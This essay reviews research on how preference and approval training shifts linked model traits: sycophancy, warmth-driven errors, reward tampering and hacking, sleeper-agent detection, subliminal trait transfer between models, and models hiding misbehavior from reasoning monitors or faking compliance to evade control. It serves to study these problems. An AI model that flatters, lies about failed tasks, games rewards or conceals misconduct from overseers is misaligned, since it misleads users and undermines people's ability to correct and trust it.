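For *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), researchers trained open models on a general-purpose preference dataset and measured five traits that people don't usually select for when they compile such data. Scores on a test of moral judgment improved by 31% on average, but stereotypical bias rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leakage of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed.

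One kind of training therefore moved different traits in different directions, as expected if the covariances differ in sign. The averages cover several models and two training methods, but the preferences came from a single dataset. Raters in different datasets want different things, so another dataset might move the same traits the other way. The figures also don't show why each trait moved. Raters might slightly favor stereotyped answers, which would be direct selection, or the bias might come with something else they liked.

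Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, set out to change only one trait, warmth. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the result, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba.

The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions. The originals were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also larger than average when users said they were sad.

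Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The effect appeared in all five models, and controlling for reply length hardly reduced it. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, ranging from 3 points more to 13 points fewer.

Standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and math, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to preserve a relationship. A model trained on human writing may have learned that warmth and small dishonesties go together. This fits the idea that training refines a character whose traits are linked.

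The experiment measured G₁₂, the link between warmth and errors, more directly than any other study discussed here. But the models learned warmth by imitating examples, so no selector was involved. Applying the result to approval training requires assuming that approval favors warmth. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness suggest that some users do prefer warmth, but nobody has measured how strong that preference is relative to their preference for correct answers.

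### Does sycophancy lead to worse misconduct?

More alarmingly, rewarding flattery may teach a model to cheat more generally. Carson Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 by looking for a progression from sycophancy to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that scores it. Williams and colleagues describe the training sequence as carefully crafted and say that tampering was very rare. Wen and colleagues say the rewards were deliberately flawed to guide the model toward known kinds of misbehavior.

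Such spread is therefore possible, but it was rare even when researchers tried to produce it. A rare behavior can still be a risk because strong selection can make it common, as the reweighting formula showed, but only if the behavior occurs during training and the reward favors it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, and it also exploited biases that its training hadn't rewarded it for exploiting. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues linked reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, to broader misalignment. The rewards in that study came from tasks rather than anyone's approval. Both results make it more plausible that learning one way to earn reward can generalize to others, but neither shows that ordinary users' ratings would start this process.

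Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had intentionally trained to write flawed code when given a certain cue. On models that had become misleading through ordinary approval training, the method did little better than guessing. Findings from models deliberately trained to misbehave may therefore not hold for models that learned to misbehave by accident.

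Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, trained models to be more sycophantic and found that the models became more sensitive to signs that someone was testing them. The researchers measured this by showing the models text in the style of AI researchers or ordinary users and asking the models to mark their Python code in a particular way if they suspected a test.

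That side effect could make every other disposition harder to measure, since a model that is better at recognizing tests may behave differently during them. Baek and colleagues also suggest that some apparent misconduct in safety experiments is sycophancy, with the model producing the striking behavior that researchers seem to be looking for. If so, some experiments on whether sycophancy spreads may have measured sycophancy twice. Baek and colleagues examined one model's activations but couldn't distinguish this explanation from deliberate scheming.

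*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, for endorsing planted wrong answers. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy less well, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Before training, the model had corrected two of three planted answers in a small check, and 750 training steps may have been too few to overcome that resistance. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a link between this kind of training and worse calibration.

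### Separate traits inside the model

If agreement, praise and other pleasing behaviors shared one mechanism, selecting for one of them would probably increase the others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports evidence against a shared mechanism. Using the averaging method described earlier, researchers found a direction in a model's activations for each of three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user.

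In the model's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. When the researchers added one of the three directions to the activations, the corresponding behavior changed a lot and the other two barely changed. They found the same pattern in other models.

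This shows that one kind of sycophancy can change without the others changing, but not that approval training will have this effect. The researchers pushed the activations in one chosen direction, while training changes the weights in whatever way raises the reward, and users may like both agreement and praise. A better test would reward only agreement, on prompts where neither answer contained praise, and measure praise before and after training.

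In OLMo 3, approval-style training linked behaviors that look separate. The model became much more likely to abandon correct answers after training on preference pairs that almost never showed a model doing this. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs most suspected of causing the change, but this had little effect, although the same filtering method had worked for other behaviors. Training on a subset chosen to maximize sycophancy raised it hardly more than training on a random subset of the same data. Six other methods that train on the contrast between good and bad answers also increased yielding at least as much as DPO did.

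The link therefore seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. This makes it harder for developers to prevent side effects by screening their training data, because each pair can look harmless. Nobody's approval was involved here, but ratings that consistently favored the more capable of two models could have a similar effect.

Researchers could look for such links without knowing in advance which traits matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, a technique from Chen and colleagues that automatically finds a direction in a model's activations for a trait described in plain language. Developers can use the direction to monitor or suppress the trait. In principle, a developer could track a hundred such directions during approval training and see which ones moved. But a direction can reflect tone rather than the trait itself,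 as the attempt to trace sycophancy through open models' training data showed, so developers would still need to check any movement against the model's behavior.

### Does training against sycophancy improve other traits?

If traits change together under selection, training against sycophancy could have useful side effects. The clearest example from a commercial developer comes from Anthropic, where training on relationship advice coincided with improvement across other kinds of personal guidance. The cold-style models offer a little more support, since training for directness sometimes reduced factual errors, but the researchers were training for a style, not specifically against sycophancy.

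Mixing standard safety data into the training worked less well. Williams and colleagues tried this with safety data making up as much as 75% of the total. Harmful behavior hardly fell in the conversations about temptation, even though scores on public sycophancy and toxicity tests improved.

They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is the kind of substitution predicted in the previous section's invented example, but it happened in an actual training run with simulated users.

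Training against sycophancy can also damage the model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) includes a trial that left out part of the proposed reward. Sycophancy in SmolLM3 fell to exactly zero because the model had started giving the same answer to every question. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen this version, even though its accuracy ended near 50%, the expected score for giving one answer throughout a balanced test.

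*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures ordinary accuracy alongside sycophancy, so a change in accuracy would not go unmeasured. Each training pair contains a plain question and the same question from a user who prefers a wrong answer. As the title indicates, the approach helps with both sycophancy and jailbreaks. But this doesn't show that the two problems share a cause, or that fixing one would fix the other.

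### Which links have researchers measured?

It is well established that training on simulated approval directly rewards some harmful traits. Models learned to be persuasive when wrong, and to lie about bookings, because those behaviors earned higher rewards. These results make it likely that approval can select for traits a developer isn't checking, provided those traits can fool the person or model giving approval.

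The links between traits are less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a link between warmth and error, and Blank and colleagues measured one between favoring a larger model's answers and yielding to pushback. Both teams controlled their experiments well, but neither used people's approval to select traits. The study of five traits used general preference data, but it did not establish which changes were correlated responses. None of these studies followed the whole chain from real users' ratings, through a trait those users like, to a different trait they never see.

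The remaining links are assumptions. No experiment here measured whether approval training changes how a model behaves alone on a long task, so the −0.3 in the worked example could just as well be zero or positive. Results from small open models also don't establish that the correlations have the same sign in much larger commercial models, or that the sign stays the same from one release to the next.

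Researchers could test this with existing user ratings. They would train copies of one model on the ratings at several strengths, train another copy with the labels reversed, and leave one copy without this training for comparison. Beforehand, they would choose a list of dispositions to measure, such as admitting mistakes during unattended work, and keep them out of every reward and release decision. If a disposition changed more as training strength increased, and changed in the opposite direction when the labels were reversed, that would be good evidence of a correlated response to approval training.

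## What would repeated selection do over many generations of models?

Selection too weak to have a noticeable effect in one release could change a trait a great deal if every release repeated it. That depends mostly on how much of the change each new model inherits from the last.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each trained model becomes the starting point for the next round of training. Training multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no trait (the chance that an answer has it, divided by the chance that it doesn't) by e^(β × reward gap). If the gap stays the same, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every time:

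log-odds after n generations = starting log-odds + n × β × reward gap

If a trait appears in 5% of answers and β × gap is 0.2, one generation raises its share to 6%, which few tests would detect. The share reaches 28% after 10 generations and 74% after 20. At five updates a year, roughly OpenAI's pace with GPT-4o, 20 generations would take four years.

Under drift, each generation instead adds a random step with a mean of zero. In the table, these steps have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical random step is about as large as the step produced by selection.

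| Generations | Selection alone | Drift alone (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 3.4% to 7.2% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 2.3% to 10.3% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 1.5% to 15.4% |
| 20 | 74.2% | 0.9% to 23.3% |

Random steps partly cancel, so drift grows with the square root of the number of generations, while the change from selection grows in proportion to the number itself. After 20 generations the two are easy to tell apart. Four releases contain only three steps, after which the selected change is 1.7 times the standard deviation of the random one. If both forces were acting, a researcher who already knew the typical size of the random steps would have about a 41% chance of detecting the selection at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would take eight steps.

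Detecting the upward push would probably take more than eight generations. The table's step of 0.2 is invented, but the open model families that Yang and colleagues tested give a rough idea of real step sizes. The nine changes they measured during preference training average +0.08 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If successive releases behaved like that, detecting the push would take more than 100 of them. However, the nine changes are not independent, they come from training stages rather than releases, and their true average could be zero. Some recipes also move a trait much faster. OLMo 3's rise in yielding from 12% to 32% is a step of 1.2, six times the table's.

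Selection can reverse direction even if the reward model never changes. Five rounds of training at β = 0.2 then have the same effect as one round at β = 1, because the exponents add. In the earlier example, where corrections usually score low but occasionally score very high, agreement rises from 30% to 31.8% in the first generation and then falls in each of the next four, ending at 15.5%. It falls because the high-scoring corrections become more common, which raises the average reward for correcting above the reward for agreeing. Assuming a constant gap between these rewards therefore means making an assumption about the answers as well as the raters.

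### How much of the change does the next model inherit?

The calculation so far assumes that each model inherits all of the accumulated change in log-odds. Pre-training a new model from scratch would prevent this, at least for the weights. Suppose instead that each new model keeps only a fixed share of the accumulated change, and that approval training then adds the usual 0.2.

| Share inherited | Trait after 20 generations | Level it approaches |
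|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.2% | 100% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Losing a tenth of the change in each generation is enough to stop the trait at 28%. If a new model inherits nothing, repeated selection does no more than a single round.

A trait could pass from one model generation to the next through several channels besides weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes developers using model-written text throughout the later stages of training, as example answers and preference data, and to check answers in reinforcement learning. Makers of open models commonly train them on the output of closed commercial ones. A developer may also deliberately copy an earlier model's style, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o's. Logs of past conversations could plausibly carry traits too, though the experiments described below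 don't test this.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the replies made up entirely of numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

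Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested teaching between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions, using three animals. The largest rise in how often the student named the animal was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs, and the rate fell in four of the six cases. Subliminal learning could therefore pass dispositions between successive updates of one pre-trained model, but probably not to a model pre-trained from scratch.

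Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model family. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

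Researchers have also tested traits other than animal preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in an agentic environment, where a model takes actions instead of just answering, can pass to a student this way, though the effect is again sensitive to the set-up. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes pick up a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical. If so, a trait could change into a related one as it passes down a line of models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cautions that, in all the animal experiments, a student that names owls may have inherited the teacher's preference for them or may just have become more likely to mention them.

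Sycophancy itself has had one weak test. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to endorse users' false statements and then had it write random number sequences. A student model that had learned to correct users scored about 94% for sycophancy after training on 250 of these sequences. The researchers scored answers by their similarity to reference sentences, which is a crude way to detect sycophancy. Such a sudden jump also needs to be replicated in a modern model.

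### Traits carried by correct answers

Ordinary text may carry a disposition further than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios. They pushed one copy toward accepting a risk of harm to people in pursuit of its assigned goal, and the other toward avoiding that risk. Both copies then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only correct answers, matched the questions across the two copies, and fine-tuned three smaller models with different base models on those answers.

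Besides learning science, the students came to avoid harm at rates close to their teachers'. On tests where an AI manager had to choose between its goal and someone's safety, the two teachers avoided harm in 56.3% and 24.9% of scenarios. Students based on the older Qwen2.5 avoided it in 58.7% when trained on the first teacher's answers and 31.0% when trained on the second's. For students based on IBM's Granite, the rates were 51.5% and 28.1%.

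These results allow a rough estimate of the share inherited. In log-odds, the Qwen2.5 students kept about 85% of the difference between their teachers, and the Granite students kept about 74%. At those shares, the trait that starts at 5% in the table would settle between 10% and 17%. But these were the two largest effects. When the teachers came from Mistral AI, the Granite students barely differed from one another. The teachers in these results had also been trained to differ, and real developers mix text from many sources, which should dilute any single teacher's influence.

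Cleaning the data only partly reduced the difference between the students. The two teachers would have chosen a different next word or word fragment at only about 2% of positions in the answers, and leaving those positions out of training cut the difference by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. Paraphrasing the answers with another model didn't remove the difference either. Later preference training on safety data made the students more careful, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than those taught by the unmodified one (39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5).

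A later round of approval training therefore needn't erase a trait that a model inherited, even when the training pushes against it. Training on lists of numbers may fail to pass a trait between model families, where training on ordinary answers succeeds, because word choices can affect any model, while patterns in the numbers may affect only close relatives of the model that wrote them. Nobody has shown that sycophancy passes between models in this way, although OLMo 3 picked up a habit of yielding from preference pairs written by Qwen models.

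### Traits passed on by judges

A judge model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, told to love a particular animal, supplied the preferences. The researchers labeled the list that this instruction made relatively more likely as better, and the one it made relatively less likely as worse. They then trained the neutral model on these pairs.

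For cats and lions, the student's preference for the animal rose compared with a control, and it fell when the researchers swapped the "better" and "worse" labels. The effect therefore passed the reversal test, even though the judge's preference had no visible connection to the content. In some cases the effect grew in a second round, when the trained model wrote new lists for the same judge. The effect was weakest for pandas. The main experiment used the judge's internal probabilities, whereas developers usually ask a judge for a verdict in words. The researchers ran only preliminary trials with such verdicts.

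Tang and Yen got a related result across model families. Their student models wrote their own answers, and the Qwen3 teachers only scored them. The Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting scorer and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. A developer that starts every model from scratch but keeps the same AI judge could therefore reproduce an old disposition each time.

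*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a useful check for this. Researchers train two student models under judges that prefer different animals, then compare the students so that any change common to both cancels out. A developer could likewise compare students trained under an old judge and a new one.

### When raters' tastes are limited or change

The smooth rise to 74% also requires users to keep wanting more of the trait, but there is evidence that they like only so much validation. If the reward gap shrinks to zero as agreement approaches 40%, agreement that starts at 5% reaches 19% after 10 generations and 32% after 20. For the first four generations, this path is almost indistinguishable from the one without a limit (9.3% with the limit, 10.5% without), so an early rise is a poor guide to where a trait will stop.

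Selectors also change what they reward. Steps in log-odds add up, so 12 generations that reward agreement and eight that penalize it equally strongly leave the trait at 10.5%, the same as four generations of steady selection for agreement. A developer that alternated between the two would produce no net change, even though selection acted in every generation.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model theoretically how long trained behavior lasts after the selector changes. Their agent can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often people have rewarded each choice in a given situation. Suppose people reward the agent 100 times for following the rule, and a developer then moves it to a test environment that rewards only completing the task. The agent needs another 100 or so rewards before it breaks the rule half the time,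 but it will probably break the rule for the first time after about 12.

By analogy, if a developer penalized sycophancy heavily for one release and then returned to training on users' ratings, average sycophancy would stay low for a while, but isolated lapses would appear much sooner. The learner in this model is idealized, and the researchers support the model only with experiments on small neural networks, which they say don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

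Their model also gives a different endpoint from the simple calculation. In each generation, one verdict applies to all copies of an agent, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. If the verdict favors the task in 80% of generations, the line that grows fastest has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. A line whose copies all chose the task would die out the first time the verdict favored the rule. By the same logic, if the public rewarded agreement in 70% of generations and candor in the rest, the fastest-growing line would agree 70% of the time rather than always.

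That result depends on all the copies sharing one verdict. If each copy gets a separate verdict, always choosing the more often rewarded action is best. If the verdict is shared half the time, the best share in the 80% example rises to 88%. A thumbs-down applies to one answer, so it is closer to a separate verdict, while withdrawing a release, as OpenAI did in April 2025, affects every copy at once. Training on ratings could therefore keep pushing models toward agreement, while the threat of withdrawal favors keeping some candor.

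### Where new variation comes from

Selection slows once nearly every answer has a trait. But in a real line of models, new data and training methods keep adding variation, and the 2026 simulation of alignment and values shows why that variation matters.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how much it helps the model on a test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies. A belief that helps on the test but does harm counts as deceptive, so flattery that pleases raters and misleads users would fit the definition.

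The correlation between the two numbers largely determined the share of deceptive beliefs after selection. With no correlation, a quarter of the possible beliefs were deceptive, but after selection about 35% of the beliefs in the population were. With perfect correlation, none were. In this simplest version, stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs (19% to 21%).

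Copying alone can only spread beliefs that some model already holds. When copies could also swap beliefs at random, the average test score under the strongest selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did no more good. With this kind of mutation, their average true value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. The paper also suggests that beliefs of little use on the test can spread along with more useful ones, much as a gene can spread because it sits next to a favorable one. Such spread would be a correlated response to selection.

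Improving the test over time reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered test scores, which a company competing on benchmarks might not accept. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value when done alone. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by about nine percentage points without lowering scores.

These results depend on settings that Jonathan Eicher, who wrote the simulation, chose rather than measured, including the correlation, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. The simulated beliefs are also independent of one another, which the earlier results on linked traits make doubtful. Of the quantities in this section, researchers have come closest to measuring the size of a training step and the share inherited. Nobody has measured the correlation between what raters approve of and what is good for users across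 the whole range of things a model might say, and the simulation's results depended mostly on that correlation.

### Does penalizing flattery produce subtler flattery?

GPT-5's training penalized sycophancy while users' feedback still had some influence. If users like agreement and the scorer catches only blatant sycophancy, the answers that do best will please users without being penalized. Similarly, people who flatter obviously get a bad reputation, so successful flatterers are harder to spot.

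The model doesn't have to intend to hide anything. The results below repeat the earlier invented example, in which the penalty covers open flattery but not the omission of bad news, and assume that each model inherits everything from the one before it.

| Generations | Open flattery | Leaving out bad news | Candid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.8% | 68.6% |
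| 3 | 1.4% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 66.9% | 33.0% |

The early gain in candor doesn't last. By the fifth generation, open flattery has almost disappeared, and two thirds of the answers leave something out. The penalty still helps, because approval alone would have left only 11% of answers candid by then.

The best evidence that something like this happens in real training involves a different kind of misconduct. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models for misbehavior that appeared in their written reasoning. According to Brennan and colleagues' summary, strong enough pressure led the models to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it. Similarly, the booking model that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered data replaced one harmful tactic with another.

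Users are unlikely to catch subtler forms of sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues' participants found even the openly validating chatbot about as objective as the critical one. If Conlon and Schwardmann's participants marked down the more flattering version because they noticed the flattery, selecting for approval would favor flattery that people don't notice, even without a penalty.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a theoretical paper by two of the same researchers, models AI systems that can comply, appear to comply or evade control, under human evaluators who make mistakes. In the model, genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is strong enough to discourage misconduct but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes more advantageous. Good behavior established by control also erodes once the controls are lifted, unless people keep rewarding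 it. Like Eicher's simulation, the model shows what can follow from a set of assumptions.

For sycophancy, the argument is plausible but untested. Overt praise fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but that could mean the model became more honest or only that its sycophancy became less obvious. Anthropic's improvement across personal guidance is only weak evidence against substitution. A better test would give both the old and the new model plans with a planted flaw, written by users who are clearly proud of them, and count how often each model mentions the flaw. This would catch polite, balanced answers that leave out the flaw, which a flattery detector would miss.

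### Competition for audiences

A developer can stop rewarding a trait, but competition for users may still favor it. *Moloch's Bargain*, by El and Zou, found that competing for simulated audiences made models more deceptive. Over many generations, such competition could undo a developer's efforts to select against a trait. A company that penalized something users liked would lose some of them to a company that didn't, and might then relax the penalty, as the demand for warmth after GPT-5 suggests.

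How far repeated selection would push a trait depends on whether people can see it. Users seem to want only so much flattery, so competition should push assistants to about that limit. A false claim in a sales pitch has no such limit if customers believe it, because nothing about it puts them off. Competition could therefore do more harm through traits that people never notice than through the sycophancy they complain about.

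El and Zou used models to simulate their audiences, so the preferences that drove the result came partly from those models. The simulated market described earlier comes closest to a contest over several generations, but the copying there changed only the agents' instructions. Measuring how strongly an audience selects would require putting successive generations of competing assistants in front of real users, which none of these experiments did.
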